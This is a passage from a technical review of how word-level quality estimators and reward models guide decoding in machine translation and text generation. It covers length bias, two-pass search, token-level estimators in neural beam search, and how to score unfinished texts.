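Translations became 6% longer with probabilities and almost 10% longer with labels. BLEU fell while METEOR rose, and Logacheva attributes both changes to length. Extra words lower BLEU, but METEOR also rewards covering more of the reference, which a longer translation is more likely to do. The higher METEOR scores are therefore poor evidence that the translations were better.

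Logacheva describes the length bias without deriving it, but it follows from the definition of the feature. If word *j* has the score *q*<sub>j</sub> and the feature has the weight *λ*, the decoder ranks a hypothesis *e* by

$$\text{score}'(e) = \text{score}(e) + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{L} q_j = \text{score}(e) + \lambda L \bar{q}$$

where *L* is the number of words and *q̄* their average score. Probabilities and labels are never negative, so no additional word can lower the sum, however bad it is. Suppose a three-word translation has probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, and a four-word version with a superfluous word has 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4. The average drops from 0.9 to 0.7, but the sum rises from 2.7 to 2.8, and the feature favours the worse translation. This matters throughout the search because Moses compares hypotheses that cover the same number of source words. One that uses more output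 words to do so collects more scores.

The definition also suggests why labels lengthened the output more. The English–German estimator labelled only 10.7% of words as BAD on its own test data, so about nine in ten words added a full point and the label feature was close to a word count. Probabilities add less per word. In the reranking experiments, which used other estimators, the average probability for a sentence was between about 0.4 and 0.7.

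Tuning can remove the bias because Moses already has a feature that counts output words. Raising the charge per word by *δ* has the same effect as subtracting a constant from every quality score:

$$\lambda \sum_{j=1}^{L} q_j - \delta L = \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{L}\left(q_j - \frac{\delta}{\lambda}\right)$$

If *δ* is half of *λ*, a word with a probability below 0.5 lowers the total, and only a word above 0.5 raises it. Tuning would favour this adjustment because it compares the output with human translations, which penalises excess length. Consistent with this, the English–German translations averaged 18.48 and 18.64 words when all weights were tuned together, about the same as without the feature.

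Retuning after decoding was less dependable. It shortened the translations made with labels from an average of 20.43 words to 18.8, and BLEU recovered to 26.1, but the translations made with probabilities stayed at 19.77 words. On German–English, the length bias was smaller before retuning (26.8 and 26.9 words against 26.2), and retuning removed nearly all of it in both cases.

### Searching twice

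The estimator in Logacheva's decoder had to work without later words and with little memory of earlier ones. Luong, Besacier and Lecouteux (2014), in *An Efficient Two-Pass Decoder for SMT Using Word Confidence Estimation*, avoided both restrictions by waiting until there were complete sentences to score. Their method, for French–English translation, has four steps:

1. Moses translates the sentence as usual. It saves the 1,000 best complete translations and its search graph, a record of the hypotheses it built. Each edge of the graph adds a phrase to a hypothesis and changes its score.
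2. An estimator labels every word in the 1,000 translations as good or bad. It can use context on both sides, the word's place in the sentence's syntax tree, and even whether the word appears in Google Translate's version.
3. For each labelled word, the algorithm finds the edges whose phrases contain it. It raises their scores if the word is good and lowers them if it is bad.
4. A second search finds the path with the best total score through the altered graph.

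In the most successful version, every word changes an edge's score by the same amount. If *t(E)* is the score that edge *E* adds, *s*\* the score of the best translation from the first search, and *n*\* its number of words, the update for one word is

$$t'(E) = \begin{cases} t(E) + r & \text{if the word is good} \\ t(E) - r & \text{if the word is bad} \end{cases} \qquad r = \alpha\,\frac{|s^*|}{n^*}$$

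The coefficient *α* sets the weight of the labels. Dividing by the number of words makes *r* a fraction or multiple of the average score per word, which keeps it on the same scale as the decoder's scores.

Luong and colleagues illustrate this with *identifier et mesurer les facteurs de mobilisation*. The first search ranks "identify the cause of action" highest, although it omits *mesurer* ("measure") and mistranslates the end of the phrase. This translation scores −29.9061 and has six tokens, counting the full stop, so each label has a value of 2.4922 when *α* is one half.

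| | identify the cause of action . | identify and measure the factors of mobilization |
|---|---|---|
| Score after the first search | −29.91 | −40.09 |
| Words labelled good | 4 | 7 |
| Words labelled bad | 2 | 0 |
| Change | +4.98 | +17.45 |
| Score in the second search | −24.92 | −22.64 |

The correct translation now scores 2.28 higher than the wrong one. That margin is smaller than the value of one good label, and the correct translation is one token longer. If good words added nothing and bad words subtracted twice as much, the difference between a good and a bad word would be the same, but the wrong translation would still score higher, at −39.87 to −40.09. So this method also rewards length when the estimator labels the extra words good, although it now penalises bad words. Luong and colleagues do not report the lengths of their translations.

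A long context does not interfere with recombination here, because the decoder finishes merging hypotheses before the estimator scores anything. The second search only adds up precomputed scores on a fixed graph, so it can choose a translation that was not among the 1,000 candidates, but not one that the first search pruned.

The method gives up some accuracy in return. Each translation of a source word receives only one label, taken from the highest-ranked candidate that contains it, and the algorithm applies this label wherever that translation occurs in the graph. The estimator can use later words to assign the label, but those words may come from a different translation of the sentence. In the earlier example of the female friend, an estimator might correctly mark "Mon" as bad in "Mon chère amie". The algorithm would then also penalise "Mon amie", where "Mon" is right.

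### Estimated labels and perfect labels

Luong and colleagues trained their estimator on 10,000 sentences and tested the method on another 881. For comparison, they reranked finished candidates with the system from their earlier paper, *Word Confidence Estimation for SMT N-best List Re-ranking*, which turns the word labels into six extra scores for each sentence. They also repeated the experiments with perfect labels, obtained by comparing each candidate with a human correction.

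| Method | BLEU with estimated labels | BLEU with perfect labels |
|---|---|---|
| First search only | 52.31 | 52.31 |
| Reranking | 52.77 | 58.10 |
| Second search, same reward for every edge | 53.80 | 60.18 |
| Second search, reward proportional to the edge's score | 53.32 | 59.98 |

A second search gained about three times as much as reranking with estimated labels (1.49 points against 0.46). Luong and colleagues suggest this is because the search graph contains many more translations than the candidate list, and because a sentence-level score blurs the penalty for an individual wrong word. *Find the errors, get the better* (Luong, Besacier and Lecouteux, 2017) also reports larger gains from a second search than from reranking.

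The way the researchers chose the coefficients weakens the comparison. They had no separate development set, so they split the 881 test sentences in half, tuned on each half and applied the result to the other. No sentence influenced its own coefficients, but both halves came from the same material, which made the conditions favourable. The score of 53.80 is also the best of four variants on those sentences. The other three still beat reranking, the weakest by only 0.3 points.

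Two of the variants used probabilities instead of labels and did slightly worse, at 53.24 and 53.07. Logacheva found the opposite in her tuned English–German decoder, though there a bad label added nothing to the total, whereas here it subtracts from it. Still, these results are another reason to doubt that coarse labels were the main problem in her experiment.

The accuracy of the labels had a larger effect than the choice between reranking and a second search. Reranking with perfect labels scored 58.10, while a second search with estimated labels scored 53.80. In the second search, estimated labels raised the score by 1.49 points, 19% of the 7.87-point gain from perfect labels. The estimator's F1 score was 0.88 for good words and 0.42 for bad ones. This gives an F1-mult of about 0.37, close to that of Logacheva's extended estimator with sentence-wide features, though the data are different.

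"Perfect" has a narrow meaning here. *Automatic Quality Assessment for Speech Translation Using Joint ASR and MT Features* (Le, Lecouteux and Besacier, 2016) describes how the Grenoble group made such labels for 10,881 corrected French–English news translations, the same number as in the 2014 experiments. A program aligns the machine's output with the correction. Exact matches, synonyms and words with the same stem count as good, while substituted and superfluous words count as bad. As before, omissions go unmarked. Non-professional translators on a crowdsourcing platform wrote the corrections. A professional checked 311 of them and judged that 87.1% improved on the machine's version.

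Perfect labels also reveal which words a particular correction contains. The high baseline of 52.31 suggests that the BLEU scores used the same corrections as references. If so, the decoder with perfect labels had indirect access to the text it was scored against. A decoder guided by an estimator that recognised good translations flawlessly, but had no information about which of several acceptable wordings the corrector had picked, would probably score lower than 60.18.

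Even so, perfect labels made 13.1% of the sentences worse by an edit-distance measure, almost as many as the 13.9% that estimated labels made worse. The main difference was that perfect labels improved 62.5% of the sentences, compared with 28.7% for estimated labels. Possible reasons for the remaining damage include aspects of the design such as labels carried over from one candidate to another, unmarked omissions and the bonus for length.

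Marie and Max's rewriting experiment gives a second, smaller estimate of the gain from better word-level information. When they prevented their system from changing any phrase that already matched the reference, BLEU rose from 43.4 to 44.9. The system still had to find its own replacements for the remaining phrases, so this tests only the benefit of knowing which phrases to keep.

Context on both sides may explain why Luong and colleagues gained 1.49 points and Logacheva gained 0.4, but the experiments also differed in their languages, texts, estimators and probably kinds of reference. Neither group ran the same estimator with and without later words to see how the translations changed.

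### Other ways to use the whole sentence

Decoders can also benefit from information from complete sentences without a word-level quality estimator. In *Multi-Pass Decoding With Complex Feature Guidance for Statistical Machine Translation*, Marie and Max (2015) repeated the whole search several times, using a reranker to guide it. The reranker used features that are too slow to compute during decoding or that need a finished sentence, including neural language model scores and measurements of the syntax tree.

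In Marie and Max's example, Moses translated a French sentence as "a means of transport safer is the subway", and the reranker chose "the safest means of transport is the subway" instead. They compared the two versions, took the phrase translations that occurred only in the reranker's choice, such as "safest" for *le plus sûr*, and moved them to a separate phrase table. They then retuned the decoder so that it could give this table more weight than the main one, and translated the sentence again. The decoder thus received information from the reranker's whole-sentence rankings as ordinary phrase scores, which need no additional memory.

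Up to four rounds of search followed by a final reranking gave BLEU scores 0.5 to 1.4 points higher than a single reranking with the same features. The largest gain was on English–French medical text, from 42.8 to 44.2. The decoder's own first choice also improved on that text, from 38.8 to 43.2, so repeated searching had given the decoder most of the benefit of reranking.

Hardmeier, Nivre and Tiedemann (2012), in *Document-Wide Decoding for Phrase-Based Statistical Machine Translation*, replaced left-to-right generation with random changes to a complete translation of a document. Their decoder replaces a phrase, swaps two phrases or divides part of the source into different phrases, and keeps the change if the total score rises. Features can therefore use the context on both sides of every word, and even other sentences. The decoder holds only one version at a time, so it has no hypotheses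 to merge.

Hardmeier and colleagues used this freedom to add a model that favours words related in meaning to the preceding 30 content words, including those in earlier sentences. When the search started from the output of an ordinary beam search, adding this model changed BLEU by +0.11, +0.20 and −0.07 points on three test sets. When it started from a random translation, the search took 224 minutes on a test set that beam search finished in 31, and scored about one BLEU point lower with the same features. A longer search took almost 39 hours and came within 0.4 points of beam search.

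## Neural generators: the whole left context, at a computing cost

The four-word limit on Logacheva's estimator has no purpose in ordinary neural beam search, which doesn't merge hypotheses. A neural translation model computes each token's probability from the whole prefix, so two different prefixes never put it in exactly the same state. An estimator can therefore use the whole prefix too without preventing any merges.

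Neural hypotheses can still be very similar. *Exploring Recombination for Efficient Decoding of Neural Machine Translation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) gives two from a Chinese–English search: "according to some sources, the workers of these two cities" and "it has been reported that the workers of these two cities". Both continue with "have already set up". A 5-gram language model would score these words the same after either beginning, because the four words before them are the same. The neural model's scores for them total −0.94 after the first beginning and −1.08 after the second. If the second hypothesis were 0.1 ahead at "cities", it would be behind four words later, and a decoder that had merged the two at "cities" would have dropped the better one.

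Zhang and colleagues accepted that risk and merged hypotheses whenever the last four words matched and the lengths differed by at most one word. With a beam of 6, this gave about the same BLEU as an ordinary beam of 12 (37.17 against 37.11 for Chinese–English, 24.64 against 24.67 for English–German) at about twice the speed. *Massive-scale Decoding for Text Generation using Lattices* (2021) also merges hypotheses that are only approximately equivalent. An estimator that depends on words far back in the output would again conflict with merging in such decoders.

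The words to the right are still missing in any left-to-right search. Neural decoding also adds a new constraint, computing time, because the estimator is now a large network itself and, when used during the search, has to score many candidates at every step.

### Re-reading the prefix or reusing earlier work

Most current language models and estimators are transformers, networks that compute a representation of each word (a list of numbers) from that word and others in the text. The other words can come from both sides in a bidirectional model, but only from earlier in the text in a causal model.

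Suppose a bidirectional estimator has scored the French prefix "Mon", and the decoder then adds "chère". The new word can change the representation of "Mon", so the estimator may now mark "Mon" as an error, but it has to process the whole prefix again to do so. In a causal model, the representation of "Mon" stays the same whatever follows, so the decoder can store it and compute only the representation of the new word. This also means that a causal estimator cannot revise its score for "Mon".

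Language models already save computation in this way when they generate text. As *Beyond Speedup* (2026) explains, each layer stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every past token and uses them to process later tokens. At each step, the model computes keys and values only for the new token.

Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, applied the same idea to the scorer. Their method takes the *k* most probable next tokens, appends each one to the prefix, scores the results with a small causal model, and raises the probability of the tokens that score well. If the scorer had to re-read the prefix every time, it would process *k* sequences of *t* tokens at step *t*. Over *m* steps, the number of tokens would be

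$$\sum_{t=1}^{m} k\,t = \frac{k\,m(m+1)}{2}$$

which grows in proportion to *km*². With stored computations, the scorer processes only the *k* new tokens at each step, or *km* in total. For 25 candidates per step and a sentence of 40 tokens, that is 1,000 tokens instead of 20,500. For a paragraph of 200 tokens, it is 5,000 instead of 502,500, so the saving grows from about twentyfold to a hundredfold.

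Counting tokens leaves out some of the work. Each new token takes longer to process as the text grows, because it draws on all the stored ones. The decoder also needs memory to track and copy the stored computations for every candidate, and Deng and Raffel note that this memory use grows with *k* and slows generation.

How much the remaining cost matters depends on the sizes of the two models. If the computation per token is proportional to a model's size, scoring *k* candidates with a scorer of size *s* multiplies the cost of running a generator of size *g* by about

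$$1 + \frac{k\,s}{g}$$

Deng and Raffel calculate that their scorer, GPT-2 Small, multiplies the computation needed for generation by 3.4 with GPT-2 Large but by only 1.03 with LLaMA 65B. This fits the formula, since LLaMA 65B is about 80 times as large as GPT-2 Large and the proportional increase in computation is about 80 times smaller.

A small scorer was enough for Deng and Raffel because they steered only for low toxicity and for positive or negative sentiment. Estimating translation quality is harder because the estimator has to compare text in two languages and detect small errors. In 2025, Koneru and colleagues put a quality estimator as large as the generator inside neural beam search.

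### An estimator trained on marked errors

Koneru and colleagues use Tower as their generator, a translation model with seven billion parameters built from a general language model. Their estimator is a copy of Tower with an added output that gives each token a probability of being Good. They trained this output together with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. Both models divide text into the same tokens, so the decoder can easily combine their scores.

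The training labels come from MQM annotations of WMT translations. Labelling every token inside a marked error as Bad can train a causal estimator to penalise correct translations. Koneru and colleagues give the example of the German sentence *Ich spiele Tennis* ("I play tennis"). If a system translates it as "I played Tennis", an annotator marks "played", which the model may process as two tokens, "pla" and "yed". The first token is not an error, because "pla" could still become "play".

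Koneru and colleagues therefore label only the last token of a marked error as Bad, since the error is certainly complete at that point. They mask the error's other tokens, so these don't affect training, and label everything outside it as Good. They don't account for error severity in the labels.

This avoids false penalties, but it may also delay the penalty for a real error. In the *Ministerium für Innere Sicherheit* example, the most likely next token was the wrong, lower-case "inn". If an annotator marked "innere" as an error, training would mask the token "inn" and label only the end of the word Bad. Koneru and colleagues rely on the model to learn where an error begins. If it learns this poorly, it may flag the error only after the decoder has pruned the correct version.

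Most tokens in the training data are Good, so Koneru and colleagues gave each Bad token 19 times the weight of a Good one. This changes what the estimator's output means. If a token is Good with probability *p*, the output that minimises the weighted loss is

$$q = \frac{0.05\,p}{0.05\,p + 0.95\,(1-p)}$$

A token with a 95% chance of being Good should therefore receive a score of only 0.5. The tokens keep the same order, but the "probability of Good" is a pessimistic score, not a literal probability.

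During the search, the decoder ranks a partial translation with tokens *h*<sub>1</sub> to *h*<sub>n</sub> of the source *x* by a weighted average of two scores:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(h_i \mid h_{<i}, x) \;+\; \frac{1-\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(\text{Good}_i \mid h_{\le i}, x)$$

The first sum is the generator's usual score, and the second comes from the estimator. Both are average log-probabilities, so they are on a similar scale. Averaging also removes the bonus for length that Logacheva's summed scores gave, because an extra word raises the average only if it scores above the average of the words before it.

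Scoring every token in the vocabulary would take too much computation, so the estimator scores only the five most probable extensions of each of the decoder's five hypotheses, or 25 candidates per step. It can reorder these candidates, but it cannot add a token that the generator ranks sixth or lower. Koneru and colleagues set the weight *α* by reranking finished translations with different values, which took less computation than repeating the whole search for each value.

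### Agreement with human scores

Koneru and colleagues compared several scores with human ratings of English–German translations from WMT 2023. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation measures how well their rankings agree. Both are multiplied by 100 here.

| Score | Context used for each word | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
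| Generator's average log-probability | Left only | 32.32 | 16.74 |
| Token-level estimator | Left only | 40.56 | 33.96 |
| Tower adapted to score whole translations | Whole translation | 32.03 | 40.85 |
| COMET estimator | Whole translation | 44.41 | 41.29 |

The token-level estimator is clearly better than the generator's own probability. Koneru and colleagues say its correlation is twice as high, which is true of the Spearman correlation, but the Pearson correlation is only a quarter higher.

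How much the estimator loses by ignoring later words is less clear. The COMET estimator has higher Spearman and Pearson correlations, but it is a different model. The closest comparison is with the version of Tower that gives the finished translation a single score. That version has a higher Spearman correlation but a lower Pearson correlation, and it was also trained on more data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of context.

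All these figures are for complete translations. The token-level estimator used only earlier words to score each token, but the correlations averaged its scores over the whole sentence. They therefore do not measure how well it scores an unfinished translation, and it is also unclear what such a score should mean.

### Translation results

Koneru and colleagues compared using their estimator during the search with using it to rerank the 25 best finished translations. They also compared it with reranking by XCOMET-XL, used without references. Lower MetricX scores and higher XCOMET-XXL scores are better.

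| Method | English–German: MetricX | English–German: XCOMET-XXL | Chinese–English: MetricX | Chinese–English: XCOMET-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 finished translations, reranked by XCOMET-XL | 2.37 | 87.79 | 2.30 | 89.49 |
| 25 finished translations, reranked by the token-level estimator | 2.38 | 87.40 | 2.32 | 89.51 |
| Token-level estimator in the search | 2.12 | 88.95 | 2.26 | 89.82 |
| The same, with the final five reranked by XCOMET-XL | 2.09 | 89.08 | 2.24 | 90.00 |

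The second and third rows give the fairest comparison because they use the same estimator, one during the search and the other at the end. Using it during the search gave an XCOMET-XXL score 1.55 points higher on English–German, but only 0.31 points higher on Chinese–English.

Koneru and colleagues suspected that the difference came from text length, since the English sources were paragraphs and the Chinese ones were sentences. When they split the English paragraphs into sentences, translated each separately and joined the results, the advantage over reranking with XCOMET-XL fell from 1.16 points to 0.38.

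Length should matter because each additional wording choice multiplies the number of possible versions. A sentence with three independent choices between a good and a bad wording has eight versions, and a list of 25 could contain them all. A paragraph with ten such choices has 1,024 versions, and a list of 25 is unlikely to include the one with ten good choices. An estimator used during the search can influence each choice as it arises.

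The estimator did not need training on Tower's own mistakes. Koneru and colleagues trained another version on Tower's translations, with errors marked automatically by XCOMET-XL, and its results were about the same (2.11 on MetricX and 88.76 on XCOMET-XXL for English–German).

They estimate that the method doubles translation time and say that it also needs extra memory. The estimate of doubling assumes that the hardware can process many tokens in parallel, because at each step the generator processes one new token for each of five hypotheses, while the estimator processes 25. But reranking 25 translations also takes a lot of computation. The generator has to extend 25 hypotheses at every step, so it processes 25 tokens per step before any reranking, compared with about 30 for the search with the estimator. Extra computation is therefore unlikely to explain much of the gain.

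Koneru and colleagues report no human evaluation, so all the evidence for better translations comes from automatic metrics. Two metrics that use references, which the estimator did not have, both show improved quality. But learned metrics may share some of the estimator's weaknesses, and metric interference can make such gains look larger than they are. The result can also depend on the metric chosen. A third metric, the reference-based version of XCOMET-XL, gave slightly higher scores to the English–German paragraphs reranked by XCOMET-XL than to those from the new search (86.56 against 86.36), probably because the reranker was almost the same model as the metric.

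*MT-RewardTree* (2025) describes a similar experiment in which token-level reward models with 3 billion parameters guided a 14-billion-parameter language model as it translated from Chinese to English and from English to Russian. In one Chinese–English example, guidance produced a more complete translation and raised the CometKiwi score by 4.97%. This evidence also comes from automatic metrics.

### One call for all candidates

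Even with stored computations, Deng and Raffel's scorer has to process every candidate token. A scorer could use less computation by taking only the prefix as input and predicting scores for all possible next tokens at once, as a language model does with probabilities. The number of candidates would then hardly affect the amount of computation. With five hypotheses, it would process five new tokens per step instead of 25, or 1,000 instead of 5,000 for a 200-token paragraph.

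Rashid, Wu and colleagues built such a reward model in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025). On a summarisation dataset, generating a text took 2.99 seconds on average, compared with 19.4 seconds for earlier methods that call the reward model separately for each candidate. *GenARM* (2024) also uses a reward model that predicts next-token rewards directly.

The scorer gives up some flexibility for this speed. Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, describe the scores as a large table with a row for each prefix and a column for each token. A scorer that reads every candidate can, in principle, fill in each cell separately. A one-call scorer compresses the prefix into a vector *h*(*x*) of *d* numbers and combines it with a fixed vector *e*(*v*) for each token:

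$$r(v \mid x) = h(x)^{\top} w + h(x)^{\top} W\, e(v)$$

Here *w* and *W* are learned weights. The first term scores the prefix, and the second predicts how the token *v* would change that score. Because every row is computed from *d* numbers, the table's rank (the number of independent patterns in it) cannot exceed *d*. Troshin and colleagues give the example of a rule that allows only some combinations of first name and surname. With enough names, the table for such a rule can have a rank above *d*, so the model cannot reproduce it exactly.

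The restriction made little difference in the tasks tested. For toxicity and sentiment, the tables learned by Deng and Raffel's kind of scorer had few independent patterns, and a one-call version gave similar results. But toxicity and sentiment often depend on individual words, while translation errors such as wrong agreement depend on combinations of words, so the result may not carry over fully to translation. Language models do, however, handle agreement well with the same restriction on their next-token probabilities.

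### Sharing the generator's computations

A scorer can save more computation by reusing the generator's representations. Koneru and colleagues' estimator began as a copy of the generator but cannot do this, because its adapters change the representations. It has to process the text again and store its own computations.

*SyRuP* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026) leaves the generator unchanged and attaches a small scoring network, or head, to its last layer. The head estimates how well each possible next token follows the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a language model. A second signal compares the generator's token scores with and without those instructions, which requires another pass through the generator. The table gives results for the two signals combined, using a generator with 1.5 billion parameters. Another language model rated the outputs from 1 to 5.

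| Method | Time per token, relative to the generator alone | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 1.00 | 3.25 |
| Scoring head only | 1.04 | 3.43 |
| Scoring head and second signal | 2.18 | 3.95 |
| GenARM, with a separate reward model | 2.80 | 3.74 |

The head alone added 4% to the time but did worse than GenARM's separate model. The full method did better than GenARM, though most of its gain came from the second signal, which reached 3.68 without the head. A head that adds so little computing time may thus be a weaker estimator than a separate model, at least when the generator is this small. Attaching one to an unchanged translation model would remove most of the added computation that Koneru and colleagues report, but they did not test an estimator without adapters, so it is unclear how much accuracy this would lose.

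Tomani and colleagues trained a translation model that scores its own output, so it needs no separate scorer. They report gains similar to or better than those from reranking, using only the computation of a single ordinary search. However, this approach requires retraining the generator, whereas a separate estimator or head can be replaced without changing the generator.

Stored computations also help when the scorer is a separate model. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, generate several candidates for the next step of a solution, choose one with a reward model, and continue from it. Earlier methods often added the chosen step to the prompt and had the generator reprocess the whole text. Reusing the generator's stored computations reduced the time from 165.40 to 39.08 seconds in a test on mathematics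 problems with five candidates per step. It also avoids the risk that reprocessing will divide the text into different tokens and so change what the generator would write next.

In beam search, the decoder has to manage the stored computations of both models together. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation*, attached a scoring head to a model that recommends items by generating short sequences of codes. When the search drops some hypotheses and extends others, their system reorders the head's stored computations along with the generator's, so each surviving hypothesis keeps its own history.

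Yang and colleagues also tested when to apply the score. Scoring the extensions of each hypothesis before comparing them across the beam gave the best results but took the most time. Shortlisting them by probability first was faster, but the head could not recover a valuable candidate that missed the shortlist. A compromise, with full scoring only at the first step, did almost as well as full scoring throughout and took about as long as shortlisting. Their sequences are much shorter than sentences, so a translation system might need full scoring at more than the first step.

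### Generators that fill in words in other orders

Diffusion language models start with a row of masked positions and fill them in over several steps, often several at a time and not necessarily from left to right, so a word may have neighbours on both sides before the text is finished. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Masked Diffusion for Provable Self-Correction*, trained such a model to score each word it has filled in, using the context on both sides, and to mask low-scoring words again so that it can replace them. In "I eat a apple strudel", the word "apple" shows that "a" is wrong, but a causal estimator would have scored "a" before "apple" existed. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BackPlay*, added a similar scoring head to an unchanged diffusion model and trained it specifically to find early mistakes using words that appeared later. Both methods improved code generation,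 but neither paper tests translation.

The right context in these models is often incomplete. In *FastGuide*, Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal (2026) study a method that fills the remaining gaps with provisional guesses so that it can apply a reward model that expects a whole text. The score therefore depends partly on words that the final text may not contain. The method also needs a lot of computation, because at every step it runs the reward model and traces the score back to individual words. FastGuide makes generation up to 4.4 times faster by reusing the result for several words. However, Thaker and colleagues found that reward guidance made words chosen at the same time more likely to conflict, so their system recomputes the generator's predictions after each word it adds.

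## What a score for an unfinished text should predict

The score of a finished translation measures how good the translation is. For an unfinished translation, the score could record whether the prefix contains an error so far, or it could be a prefix value, which is a forecast of the finished text's quality. That forecast could be for either the average completion or the best one.

These can differ after a single word, as in the earlier example of translating "My dear friend" into French, when the friend is a woman. "Mon" contains no error yet, because "Mon amie" is correct French. The best completion is therefore fairly good, although "Mon amie" leaves out "dear". But if the generator usually continues with "cher", the average completion has the wrong gender.

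The Good and Bad labels that Koneru and colleagues used in neural beam search record errors in the text so far. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of scorer, both common in mathematical reasoning. One checks each step of a solution for mistakes, and the other estimates the chance that the solution will still reach the right answer. The two scores can differ because a step can contain no mistakes and still not help reach the answer.

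### Average or best completion

Suppose the decoder has to choose between two prefixes. Completions of prefix A have a quality of 0.9 one time in five and 0.3 otherwise. Completions of prefix B have a quality of 0.6 or 0.5 equally often. B has the higher average quality (0.55 against 0.42), but A has the higher maximum (0.9 against 0.6).

Which one the decoder should keep depends on what happens next. If the system samples *n* completions and keeps the best, the expected quality is 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.8ⁿ for A and 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.5ⁿ for B:

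| Completions sampled | Prefix A | Prefix B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.420 | 0.550 |
| 2 | 0.516 | 0.575 |
| 3 | 0.593 | 0.588 |
| 4 | 0.654 | 0.594 |
| 10 | 0.836 | 0.600 |

A overtakes B at three completions, provided the system can recognise the best one. If it picked among them at random, A would stay at 0.42 however many it sampled. A prefix scorer is therefore hard to judge separately from the search around it. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that researchers should test the generator, the scorer, the search and the computing budget as one system.

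Predicting the average final score is the older choice in translation. *Decoding with Value Networks for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) trained a network to predict the BLEU score a partial translation would reach if the translation model finished it, and combined this prediction with the model's own probability during beam search.

Rashid and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper on one-call scorers that the score should predict the reward of the best completion. In their example, after one opening the generator is equally likely to produce the best possible reply, which has a reward of 6, or a reply with a reward of −6. A different opening always leads to a reward of 4. The average rewards are 0 and 4, so a scorer that predicts averages steers the decoder away from the best reply. They conclude that a prefix's value should not depend on the generator, since the method is supposed to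 improve the generator.

That goes too far, I think, would be the natural reaction of anyone who has to run the decoder with a limited beam.

The generator still determines which completions the decoder will consider. If the scorer stays in use after the opening words and can tell the two continuations apart, the decoder will reach the reward of 6, and an average of 0 is too pessimistic. But Koneru and colleagues' decoder, for example, scores only the five most probable extensions of each hypothesis, so it would miss the good continuation if it ranked sixth.

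### The exact rule for one token at a time

Many methods aim for a compromise between the generator's usual output and the highest reward. They multiply the probability of each complete text *y* by an exponential of its reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here *π* is the generator's original distribution, *r* is the reward, *β* sets the strength of the steering, and *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains that training a language model on the reward with a penalty for KL divergence would ideally produce this same tilted distribution. KL divergence measures how far the new distribution has moved from the original.

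The formula applies to complete texts, but a decoder has to choose the next token. The probability that a tilted text begins with the prefix *p* is the sum over all completions *c*:

$$\pi^*(p \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\sum_c \pi(p \mid x)\,\pi(c \mid x,p)\,e^{\beta r(x,pc)} = \frac{\pi(p \mid x)\,W(p)}{Z(x)}$$

where *W(p)* is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the generator's own completions of *p*. Dividing the probability of *p* followed by the token *v* by the probability of *p* gives the rule for the next token:

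$$\pi^*(v \mid x,p) = \pi(v \mid x,p)\,\frac{W(pv)}{W(p)}$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so the decoder multiplies each token's original probability by the expected exponentiated reward of its completions and rescales the results to sum to one.

To compare *W* with the average and the best completion, it helps to convert it back to the scale of the reward with $V_\beta(p) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log W(p)$. For the two prefixes in the example, this gives:

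| Strength of steering, *β* | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Very large | 0.90 | 0.60 |

With weak steering, the value is the average score of the generator's completions. As steering gets stronger, the value approaches the score of the best completion the generator can produce.

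Even a scorer that predicts average quality perfectly does not produce the tilted distribution. If the generator gives A and B equal probability and *β* is 5, the exact rule chooses A 57% of the time, but a decoder that puts the average quality in the exponent chooses it only 34% of the time. The correct value also changes with *β*, so a scorer that is exact for one steering strength is not exact for another.

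Computing *W* exactly is impractical because the number of completions grows exponentially with their length. Rashid and colleagues replace *W* with a learned score for the prefix. They prove that each step of their decoder then follows a ratio of two tilted distributions, one for prefixes of the new length and one for prefixes one token shorter. These two distributions need not be consistent, so the decoder does not reproduce any single tilted distribution over complete texts. They accept this to make decoding faster.

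### Why complete texts leave prefix scores open

A reward model usually learns from pairs of complete texts, one preferred and one rejected. Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(y^{\text{preferred}}) - r(y^{\text{rejected}})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Rashid and colleagues prove that a model trained in this way may assign arbitrary scores to prefixes. The reason is that the loss contains the scores of complete texts only. An invented case with two-token texts makes this concrete. The preferred translation of "my friend" is "Mon amie", and the rejected one is "Ma amie". Three reward models give these scores:

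| | "Mon amie" | "Ma amie" | "Mon" | "Ma" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.049 |
| Model 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.049 |
| Model 3 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.049 |

All three rank the finished translations correctly and have the same loss, so training does not favour any of them. But if the generator considers "Mon" and "Ma" equally likely and *β* is 1, a decoder using Model 1 starts with "Mon" 88% of the time, compared with 50% for Model 2 and 12% for Model 3. Model 2 matches an example from Rashid and colleagues in which the whole reward arrives with the last token, so the decoder gets no guidance before then.

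Prefix scores are arbitrary in the sense that the loss does not determine them, but a real model's scores are not necessarily random. A neural network uses the same weights for a prefix as for a complete text, and many prefixes resemble short complete texts. Some of what the network has learned may therefore carry over to prefixes, though only experiments can show how much.

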